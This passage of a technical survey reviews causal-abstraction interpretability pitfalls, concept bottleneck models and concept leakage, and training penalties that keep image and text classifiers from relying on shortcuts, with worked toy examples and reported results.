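*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a follow-up competition. One team entered this part, with two methods that add nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler method raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%. It made almost no difference for the carry (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model,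 and ask for more controls.

### Swaps that activate a dormant path

A linear search can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a swap can produce the predicted output through a path the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a concept *c* is 0 or 1, and the output is 2*a*₂ + *a*₃, where *a*₁ = *c*, *a*₂ = 0 and *a*₃ = *c*. A researcher looks for the concept in a component that holds only *a*₁ and *a*₂. In that component, *a*₁ varies with the concept but does not affect the output. Changing *a*₂ would change the output, but *a*₂ is always 0. The network uses the concept through *a*₃, which is outside the component.

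| Swap into a base with *c* = 0 from a source with *c* = 1 | (*a*₁, *a*₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Whole component | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the coordinate along (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Copying along (1, 1) produces exactly the output expected for *c* = 1, and the reverse swap works too. A search that rewards successful swaps would therefore choose this direction, even though it combines a number that doesn't affect the output with one that never varies. An engineer who relied on this result and deleted *a*₁ would not change the network's output.

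Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name, Mary, to John. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping a single direction in one of the model's feed-forward blocks reduced this preference by 46.7%, while swapping the block's entire output increased it by 8%.

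Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. A small change to the example supports them. Suppose the component held (*c*, *c*) and later layers read only the second number. The concept's natural direction would be (1, 1), half of which is disconnected from the output. But copying along it would move the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which the network reaches by itself whenever *c* = 1. The problem therefore arises when the part of a direction that affects the output never varies on real inputs, not whenever another part is disconnected.

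Comparing the swap's effect with that of swapping the whole component is a good first check, but a mismatch doesn't prove an illusion. A component may contain two real effects that normally cancel, and swapping only one of them would then have a large effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to explain most cases, because they expect almost every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model to contain a direction that produces this mismatch. *Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that a direction they had validated by other experiments had a larger effect than swapping everything at the same site. Checking the size of the edit isn't conclusive either, since the edit is never longer than the difference between the two real activations.

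### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lets it be any reversible function and proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs.

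The two most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then work out the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable and put it in a coordinate of its own. After the swap, the map can return whichever activation makes the later layers give the predicted answer. Because the map does the computing, success is not evidence about how the network works. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network solves the task and has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

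Their experiments with Pythia, a family of language models, suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They used the same kind of name-completion task, on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, the swaps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random, untrained weights. A nonlinear map also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

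An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, as it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks do encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss them. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise a trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy, though they admit they have no principled way to set it.

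### Restrictions and held-out tests

Testing a map on new pairs of familiar inputs is too easy. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on such pairs, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Success on new kinds of input is therefore much better evidence that the network itself uses the variable.

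The Alpaca result passed several tests of this sort. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation using limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then kept it fixed and tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 with the first pair and 0.95 with the second. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

They also ran the search on an untrained model of the same design. It reached up to 69% on the original task, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), but scored 0% on the tests with changed inputs and instructions. Without those tests, 69% might have looked like a partial success.

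A tester of the résumé screener can combine these safeguards. The tester would first choose the layer, a linear map and a small number of dimensions, then learn the gender subspace from nursing résumés and test it on engineering résumés with new names. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the screener would show how much of the test score the search can produce by itself, and swapping the whole component would help detect a dormant path. The tester can also make a stricter comparison than most tasks allow, because editing the gender on each résumé and running it through the screener shows what the résumé's score should be after the swap.

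## Building concepts into the architecture

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, engineers can build named concepts into it. Koh and colleagues proposed a design for this in 2020, the concept bottleneck model, which has two parts:

- The *concept encoder* takes the input and produces a score for each concept on a fixed list, usually between 0 and 1.
- The *predictor* takes only those scores and produces the class. It is usually linear, so its weights show how much each concept counts towards each class.

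The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the class. The loss combines the two kinds of error, with λ setting how much the concepts matter:

loss = class error + λ × concept error

There are three ways to train the encoder and predictor. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor learns to predict the class from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1. The predictor therefore doesn't receive a score like 0.6 until someone uses the model. *Sequential* training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on its scores. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to reduce the combined loss, which usually gives the best class accuracy. It also lets the class error influence the concept scores, which causes most of the problems described below.

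### Correcting a concept at test time

A person can overwrite a wrong concept score and let the predictor recalculate. Suppose a bird classifier has scores for webbed feet (*w*) and a flat bill (*b*), and predicts "water bird" if 3*w* + 2*b* − 2.5 is above zero. In a photograph of a duck in long grass, the encoder fails to detect the feet and gives *w* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The total is 0.3 + 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.4, so the model predicts "land bird". If someone knows that the bird has webbed feet and sets *w* to 1, the total becomes 2.3 and the prediction changes to "water bird".

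A person can also give the model a hint by overwriting a score. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to convey by editing the image.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on identifying bird species and on grading arthritis from knee X-rays. They reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on both tasks, and accuracy improved further when they corrected concept scores. Later comparisons have found a larger loss of accuracy on some datasets. The table shows class accuracies that Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report for concept models with continuous scores.

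| Dataset | Ordinary network | Joint training | Independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 91.9% | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 89.3% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Everyday objects (aPY) | 86.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

### Why a bottleneck does not guarantee use of the concepts

For a bottleneck model to use the concept "webbed feet", the feet in the photograph must affect the concept's score, and the score must affect the prediction. Overwriting the score tests only whether it affects the prediction. That test would still succeed even if the encoder had based the score on water in the background. Espinosa Zarlenga cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that encoders with high concept accuracy did not necessarily rely on the relevant parts of the image. Testing whether the feet affect the score still requires matched pairs of photographs, such as the same bird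 on land and on water.

The scores may also carry information unrelated to their names. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear predictor can be accurate even if the concept layer has random weights, provided the layer is large enough. Suppose an ordinary classifier uses only *a*₁ from an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂). An untrained concept layer computes *a*₁ + *a*₂ as its "wings" score and *a*₁ − *a*₂ as its "beak" score. The average of the two scores is *a*₁, so the predictor can recover exactly what the ordinary classifier used, although the labels are meaningless.

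Shi and colleagues try to prevent this by removing the trained linear predictor. Their model scores the image and each class name on the same concepts, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's, counting only the few concepts that contribute most. When each prediction may use about five concepts, they report an average accuracy of 71.1% on four benchmarks, 2.5 points above the best earlier method. Using few concepts makes a prediction easier to inspect, but each score can still carry information beyond its concept.

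### Leakage and how to measure it

*Leakage* occurs when the prediction uses information in the concept scores beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose a model must tell ducks from gulls. Both have webbed feet, so the concept "webbed feet" cannot help. But joint training may lead the encoder to give ducks a score of 0.9 for this concept and gulls 0.6. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the predictor can tell the classes apart perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.75.

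Now suppose a gull's feet are partly hidden and the encoder gives the concept a score of 0.4. That score is wrong, but the model still correctly predicts "gull". If a person corrects the score to 1, it passes 0.75 and the model wrongly predicts "duck".

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this kind of leakage by comparing what the score and the true concept label each reveal about the class:

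task leakage = max(0, [*I*(score; class) − *I*(label; class)] / *H*(class))

*I* is mutual information and *H* is uncertainty, as in Harding's information condition. If ducks and gulls are equally common, *H*(class) is one bit. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 provide the whole bit and the concept label provides none of it, so task leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Moreau and colleagues also measure *inter-concept leakage*, where the score for one concept provides more information about another concept than the true labels would. Both measures are estimates, because a finite sample doesn't determine the mutual information of continuous scores exactly.

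Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, but an encoder can still leak information by giving the wrong answer for some classes. Galliamov and colleagues used the oracle impurity score, which is higher when individual concept scores contain more information about other concepts than they should. On the bird dataset, jointly trained models scored 4.7 with continuous concept scores and 4.3 with rounded ones, a difference within the variation between runs.

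An incomplete concept list made leakage much worse. When Galliamov and colleagues removed a random half of the concepts, the continuous model's impurity rose from 4.7 to 13.0. Removing the half that best predicted the class raised it to 16.3. This makes sense, because encoding extra information in the concept scores improves predictions more when the model lacks a concept it needs.

### Training against leakage

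Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on how much the concept scores reveal about the input. Their objective, which training should make as large as possible, is:

*I*(*Z*; *C*) + *I*(*C*; *Y*) − β *I*(*X*; *C*)

*X* is the input, *Z* the encoder's activations, *C* the concept scores and *Y* the class. The first two terms reward scores that reflect the activations and predict the class. The third, weighted by β, discourages scores from carrying other details of the input.

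On the bird dataset, the penalty reduced the jointly trained model's impurity from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its class accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. The model trained with the penalty also became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the version without it became less accurate partway through. The gains were less consistent on the animal dataset, where several models lost a little accuracy.

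The penalty may not work for the stated reason. In some comparisons, the ordinary concept models' scores contained *less* information about the input than the penalised models' scores did. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise. They also tried six values of β and could not tell which was best.

Moreau and colleagues penalise task leakage directly. Their loss squares the difference between how much a concept's score and its label each reveal about the class, so it penalises scores that reveal too little as well as too much. They also replace the linear predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept's effect on each class. They argue that when the predictor is too simple for the task, training pushes the encoder to compensate through leakage.

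The loss was tested on news articles with pictures, which the model had to sort into sport, music, food and technology. Adding the loss reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, and accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Before the loss took effect, the score for "athletic performance" differed between food, music and technology articles, although the concept has little to do with any of them. By the end of training, the difference had almost disappeared.

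The full method was also the only one of the four compared whose accuracy kept improving as more concepts were corrected. A rival model with more leakage got worse. This is stronger evidence than the leakage scores, because the method trains on nearly the same measure that those scores report. But for the news articles, a language model proposed the concepts and two other models scored them by similarity, so a "correction" here replaces the model's score with another model's score rather than a human label.

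### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If the concept list leaves out something the task requires, such as scales for recognising reptiles, a predictor given only the listed concepts cannot be accurate. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, since nobody can foresee and label every relevant concept. A useful model must therefore also get the missing information from the input.

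Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. The first, *sufficiency*, is that the rest of the model's representation contains all the information about the class that the input provides but the named concepts don't. The second, *localisation*, is that the information about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the class error after replacing every concept score with its true value. The model then has to predict well from correct concepts, while still using the extra information to supply what those concepts leave out.

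The main experiment used the bird dataset with 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. It compared an independently trained bottleneck with a *hybrid* model, whose predictor receives 500 unnamed numbers as well as the 22 concept scores.

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Correcting concepts improved the hybrid's accuracy further. Without the added loss, corrections had little effect on large hybrids, because the predictor could rely on the unnamed numbers instead of the concept scores.

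Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in the hybrid's predictor and the bottleneck's. Two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck. So the hybrid gives its largest weights to almost the same concepts as the bottleneck does, but this doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on those concepts. If each input is between 0 and 1, five inputs with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while 500 inputs with weights of 0.1 can add 50.

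This experiment is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond to corrections, which is enough to support a "must use" rule. It doesn't support a "must not affect" rule, because the 500 unnamed numbers could include information about the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for all neural networks and leaves them out of the argument. That concern is the most important objection for someone who adopted a bottleneck to exclude a shortcut. If their list of concepts is incomplete, they can accept lower accuracy, lengthen the list, or separately check what the unnamed numbers contain.

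### Corrections that make predictions worse

People will rarely check every concept, so *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone corrects only a few. It proves that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't make corrections safe. In some cases localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount.

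Correcting some concepts can be worse than correcting none. Suppose the output is *c*₁ − *c*₂ and both concepts are present, so the right output is 1 − 1 = 0. If the encoder misses both, the output is 0 − 0 = 0, which is still right. Correcting only the first gives 1 − 0 = 1, which is wrong, and correcting the second as well gives 0 again. Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss covers only the case where every concept is corrected, so it would not detect the problem.

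Verghese and colleagues add a second loss that penalises any increase in class error from correcting one more concept. During training, they sample the corrections in random order. They block this loss from changing the concept scores, since the encoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

They trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

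| Training | Average change in class error after correcting every concept | Orders in which the error at some point exceeded its starting value | Class accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | +0.0198 | — | 77.9% |
| Loss with all concepts corrected | −0.0019 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both losses | — | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With both losses, about half of the orders still included a step that increased the error, but the largest increase averaged only 0.0004, compared with 0.0054 for the first loss alone. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still make the prediction for a particular bird much worse. People also choose which concepts to check, and they may not choose at random.

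The harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what the task required. The results support Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that leaky models can be accurate and correctable, but show that the original conditions and loss were not enough. Anyone who expects people to correct a model should test the corrections those people are likely to make, including single corrections.

### Updating the path around the concepts

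The unnamed numbers in a hybrid model form a *residual path*, which carries information to the prediction without passing through the named concepts. Correcting a concept score normally leaves this path unchanged, which can cause errors if the path has learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the output is the concept score plus one residual number. The encoder gives a score of 0 when the concept is present, and the residual number is 1, so the output is 1, which is correct. Correcting the score to 1 raises the output to 2.

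Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a model that updates the residual path when someone corrects a concept. It learns how the concept scores and residual numbers vary together, and treats them as following a joint normal distribution. With one concept and one residual number, the update is:

change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept score) × change in concept score

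If that ratio is −1 in the example, raising the concept score by 1 lowers the residual number by 1, and the total stays at 1. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing designs on tasks with incomplete concept lists, and that corrections remain effective. However, the update depends on whatever correlations the model has learned. If webbed feet and water nearly always occur together in training, correcting the score for webbed feet could also change a residual number that represents water.

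### Concept layers in language models

Another problem for concept bottlenecks in text is that few datasets have concept labels. Sun and colleagues addressed this in their concept bottleneck language models (CB-LLMs) by generating the concepts and their labels automatically. According to Shi and colleagues, Sun's group scores how well a concept fits a text by comparing embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. When a CB-LLM classifies text, the whole prediction passes through a single layer of named concepts near the output.

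*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reproduced a CB-LLM on AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. The CB-LLM was 94.5% accurate in a single run, compared with an average of 94.8% for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fine-tuned on the task. Removing the concepts that most supported the predicted topic lowered that topic's probability by 0.31 more than removing random concepts did. On this easy task, the bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, and the predictor clearly used the concept scores. Neither result shows that the scores are free of leakage.

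Moreau and colleagues also tested their leakage loss on AG News, using a smaller text model. Their concept model matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 90.6%, with a task leakage of 0.005. An independently trained bottleneck was 86.6% accurate, with a leakage of 0.028.

Ranjbar and colleagues' own design, the gated concept adapter, attaches a small module to each of several layers of a language model, without starting from a list of concepts. Each module turns the activation for every word into a short list of numbers, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 reduces or keeps each number. The module then combines the results into one summary for the whole text. The final predictor receives only these summaries. But the language model's own layers still pass full activations to one another, and nothing limits the information they use to compute the summaries.

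The numbers in the summaries are named only after training. Two language models each propose a name for every number, based on the phrases that activate it most, and a third chooses between the proposals. An engineer therefore cannot specify in advance which concepts the model must use, and can only inspect what it has learned. The table gives Ranjbar and colleagues' own results.

| Task | Ordinary model | With concept adapters | Drop in probability after removing the most supportive concepts | After removing random ones |
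|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions (F1 averaged over emotions) | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| News topics (accuracy) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.396 | 0.001 |
| Toxic comments (F1) | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Missing verb in a sentence (accuracy) | 52.7% | 50.8% | 0.316 | 0.004 |

F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score fell most for emotions, especially rare ones. Most of the drop seems to come from the narrow path to the predictor, since a version without the penalties that encourage distinct concepts scored about the same (0.451). Attaching the adapters to a model that had already learned the task, and keeping that model fixed, raised the score to 0.509.

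The removal test shows that the predictor relies on particular numbers, but not that those numbers correspond to concepts. On the emotion task, the version without the concept penalties had an even larger drop (0.371). Ranjbar and colleagues make the same point about their test.

They also used the adapters to make the toxicity classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity, such as a religion or ethnic group. They kept the trained model fixed and learned a multiplier for each concept number. Swapping one identity term for another then changed the toxicity score (before conversion to a probability) by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the classifier became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention an identity above harmless ones that don't.

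The missing-verb task is the closest of these tests to text generation, because the model, a version of Qwen, chose one word from its whole vocabulary. The right word was among its top five choices 75.7% of the time with the adapters and 81.0% without them. This drop in accuracy would probably matter more in longer text, where each word affects the next, but Ranjbar and colleagues did not test open-ended generation.

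## Training a classifier to use the right concepts

Engineers can also keep a network's architecture and change what its training rewards. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss whenever an unwanted concept influences the output:

loss = task loss + λ × average of (influence of the concept on the output)²

Because the influence is squared, a concept that raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others is penalised for both. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

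### Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, *b* for the bird and *g* for the background, each 1 for water and −1 for land. Its output is *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g*, which should be 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. If bird and background agree in every training picture, the output is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*b*, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

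| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Output, water bird on water | Output, water bird on land | Penalty *w*₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | −0.4 | 0.49 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The task loss is zero in every row, so the training data don't favor the first row. Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) because both weights always receive the same adjustment.

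The background's influence on the output is *w*₂, so the penalty is *w*₂². Only (1, 0) makes both the task loss and the penalty zero, so it minimizes the total loss for any positive λ, without reducing training accuracy. But if the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, as the surgeons' ink did, no solution minimizes both terms. A small λ then only partly removes the shortcut's influence, and a large one reduces accuracy on data that still contain the shortcut.

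### From pixels to concept directions

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied this idea to the input. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and the penalty is the squared gradient of the network's log-probabilities with respect to those pixels.

Their main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reached on digits without squares. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeated the test and also found a full recovery, with accuracy rising from 78.9% to 98.8%.

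Choosing λ is difficult because validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so the λ with the best validation accuracy may still let the classifier use the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten made little difference.

They also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what the shortcut is. It trains a second network with a penalty on the pixels that had the largest gradients in the first, then a third with a penalty on the pixels from both, and so on. A person then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the second network recovered full accuracy without anyone marking pixels, but the last one began to use the squares again in some cases.

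In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) penalise the contribution of a whole region instead of the gradient at each pixel. Their method, CDEP, splits every layer's output into a part that comes from the region and a part that comes from everything else. This avoids differentiating a gradient, a step that more than doubles the memory needed for training. They tested CDEP on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained a coloured patch. The table gives F1 scores on test images without patches.

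| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.59 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.61 |

Leaving out the images with patches achieved more than half of CDEP's gain. Ross and colleagues' penalty may have scored low because memory limits prevented Rieger and colleagues from trying many settings. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, neither penalty changed accuracy on skin lesions by much more than one percentage point. So the penalties' large gains on digits with grey squares are a poor guide to their effect on medical images.

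Marking pixels cannot describe a shortcut that covers the whole picture, such as its brightness. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore penalise the gradient along a concept direction *v* in a middle layer:

penalty = (∇*f*(*a*) · *v*)²

Here *a* is the activation and *f* computes the output from it. To estimate *v*, they need to know which images contain the shortcut, but not where it is. They freeze this layer and all the earlier ones so that the concept's direction stays the same during training. They can also apply the penalty to a single class, so that a network must ignore water when recognising water birds but may still use it to recognise boats. In their heat maps, which are weaker evidence than a change in the predictions, the pixel penalty tended to fail when the shortcut was a change in brightness or faint noise spread across the image, while their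 own penalty most reliably reduced the network's attention to the shortcut.

A small or biased model may not represent a concept well enough to provide a good direction. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) takes the direction from a larger model, DINO, and trains a small network to translate DINO's activations into those of the model being corrected. This step uses only 50 to 150 example images.

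### Measuring the concept's influence

Fel and colleagues compare several measures of influence. The table shows four of them and the penalty each gives for the two-number classifier when *w*₂ is 0.5 and water and land are equally common. The concept's strength is the activation's position along the concept direction, which here is *g*.

| Measure | What it computes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes along the concept direction | 0.25 |
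| Gradient × input | That rate multiplied by the concept's strength | 0.25 |
| Deletion | The change in output when the strength is set to zero | 0.25 |
| Shuffle | The change in output when the strength is replaced by that of a random other example | 0.5 |

In a linear classifier with fixed activations, each penalty is a positive constant times *w*₂². Fel and colleagues prove that the penalties therefore select the same solutions whenever the task can be solved equally well without the concept. The constant only changes how large λ must be to have a given effect.

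The measures can disagree when the later layers are nonlinear. As in the tests of sensitivity, the gradient misses sudden jumps in the output, whereas deletion and shuffle can detect them. Shuffle also uses only strengths that occur in real examples, whereas deletion sets the strength to zero, which might never occur. If the earlier layers are still training, the network can reduce the gradient × input and deletion penalties by encoding the concept more weakly instead of ignoring it.

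The penalty measures influence on the output because influence on the loss can be zero even for a classifier that uses only the background. With a squared error of ½(output − target)², the loss changes with *g* at a rate of (output − target) × *w*₂, which is zero for any *w*₂ once the classifier fits the training data exactly. Fel and colleagues attribute this flaw to Ross and colleagues' penalty, but the published formula for that penalty uses log-probabilities summed over all classes and does not generally vanish at a perfect fit. Gupta and colleagues use the gradient of the loss but penalise only its angle to the concept direction, so their penalty doesn't shrink as the fit improves.

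Deleting the concept during training and restoring it afterwards doesn't work either. While *g* is deleted, *w*₂ has no effect on the output, so training never changes it. If *w*₂ started at 0.4, it will still be 0.4 when *g* is restored.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

The most thorough test of these penalties uses the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match. Fel and colleagues trained on 2,066 birds and tested on 256 others, each shown on both backgrounds. They estimated the background direction as a difference of means from 64 birds, also shown on both backgrounds, without using the labels "land bird" and "water bird".

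They first kept the image model DINOv2 fixed and trained only a classifier on its activations. For all seven measures they tried, worst-group accuracy was above 95% with a linear classifier and above 94% with a nonlinear one, close to the accuracy from training on balanced data.

They then trained all of DINOv2 together with a nonlinear classifier.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% |
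| Penalty at the last layer | 93% to 97.7%, depending on the measure |
| Penalty at an earlier layer | 85.9% (gradient × input) to 93.8% (shuffle) |

These are averages over three runs. Every test bird appears on both backgrounds, so if accuracy is at least 97.7% in each group, the background can change the answer for at most 4.6% of the birds in either class.

When the whole model is training, it can begin to encode the background along a new direction that the penalty doesn't cover. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from the same 128 images every 100 training steps. They also tested other intervals with the gradient × input penalty. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 500 or 5,000 steps between updates, the background's influence could grow back, and accuracy dropped temporarily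 after each update.

This is strong evidence that a penalty can remove a shortcut that fits the training labels as well as the intended concept does. But the task is unusually favourable to this method. The backgrounds are pasted in, so Fel and colleagues could produce near-perfect pairs, which gave them a clean estimate of the direction. Half of the paired images also showed a bird on the "wrong" background, so someone who could identify the birds could have labelled those images and trained on them directly.

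### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are a harder test because the shortcut is part of real images and nobody can swap it cleanly. The task is to recognise a collapsed lung without relying on the drain that doctors use to treat it. Fel and colleagues kept RAD-DINO, a model trained on X-rays, fixed and trained a linear classifier on its activations. They used 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a drain and half with neither.

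Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same kind of classifier was trained on data balanced for disease and drains. Penalising the drain direction, estimated from drain labels, closed most of this gap. A language-model agent had also picked out features that looked like shortcuts, and penalising their directions matched or beat balanced training with several of the penalties, including gradient and gradient × input.

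The improvement over ordinary training is large, but the evidence that the method beats training on balanced data is weak. Each test group had 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and averaging over three training runs does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few patients. The researchers also chose the penalty's settings by their worst-group accuracy on a validation set with only 25 patients per group.

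The penalty might do better, though, because balancing the data for drains leaves other shortcuts in place, such as the electrode leads that one version of the agent also selected. Even the balanced classifier was wrong about 44% of the time in its worst group, so matching it does not make a classifier fit for medical use.

### Rules that depend on what is visible

A penalty can also apply only in some contexts, which is how Fel and colleagues put the conditional form of requirement into practice:

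penalty = average of Σ (1 if context *k* is present, otherwise 0) × (influence of concept *k*)²

Their main example is a rule for recognising English springers, a breed of spaniel, by the tongue when it is visible and otherwise by the ears. They trained a classifier on activations from a fixed image model, DINOv3, and took both the contexts and the concepts from a sparse autoencoder with 300 features, so nobody had to mark tongues or ears in the images. The heat maps they show for the classifier are concentrated on the tongue when it is visible and on the ears when it isn't.

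They tested similar rules more directly on golf balls by covering parts of the image. They trained one classifier to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. In images with a tee, covering the tee lowered this classifier's "golf ball" score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered the score by about 7%. They trained another classifier to rely on the ball, and its score fell by about half when the ball was covered but did not fall when the tee was covered.

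These results show that a penalty can control in some detail which evidence a classifier uses, even when that evidence is a poor choice. For example, another rule made the classifier rely on a watermark. The method also depends heavily on the autoencoder, because if its "tongue" feature misses a tongue, training applies the wrong half of the rule to that image.

### Requiring a concept instead of forbidding one

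Penalising one shortcut does not ensure that a network uses the intended concept, so a "must use" rule needs a different method. Suppose each picture in the water-bird example also has a photographer's tag *t*, which is 1 for every water bird and −1 for every land bird. The output is now *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₃*t*. Penalising *w*₂ still allows every solution with *w*₁ + *w*₃ = 1, including one that uses only the tag.

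**Reversing the penalty.** Gupta and colleagues' penalty is the absolute cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the concept direction. Replacing it with 1 minus that cosine makes the network more sensitive to the concept. But the reversed penalty reaches zero only when the gradient lies entirely along the concept direction, and so the output responds to nothing else in that layer. It is therefore better suited to a concept that should dominate the decision than to one that should only contribute to it.

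**Adding concept labels.** Engineers can train a network to predict concepts as well as classes, without forcing the class prediction through a bottleneck. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *TCNL*, tried a version of this on a task with five mammals. They gave the network separate branches for head, torso, legs and shape, and trained each branch so that a second network could redraw that part of the animal from the branch's activations. They used gradients to measure how much each concept mattered to the class prediction, and compared the results with the importance people gave it.

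| | Head | Torso | Legs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The network relied most on shape, although people rated the head most important by a wide margin. Wang and Zhu explain that they constrained only the features, not how the classifier weighted them. Adding concept labels therefore helps a network encode concepts but doesn't control how it uses them.

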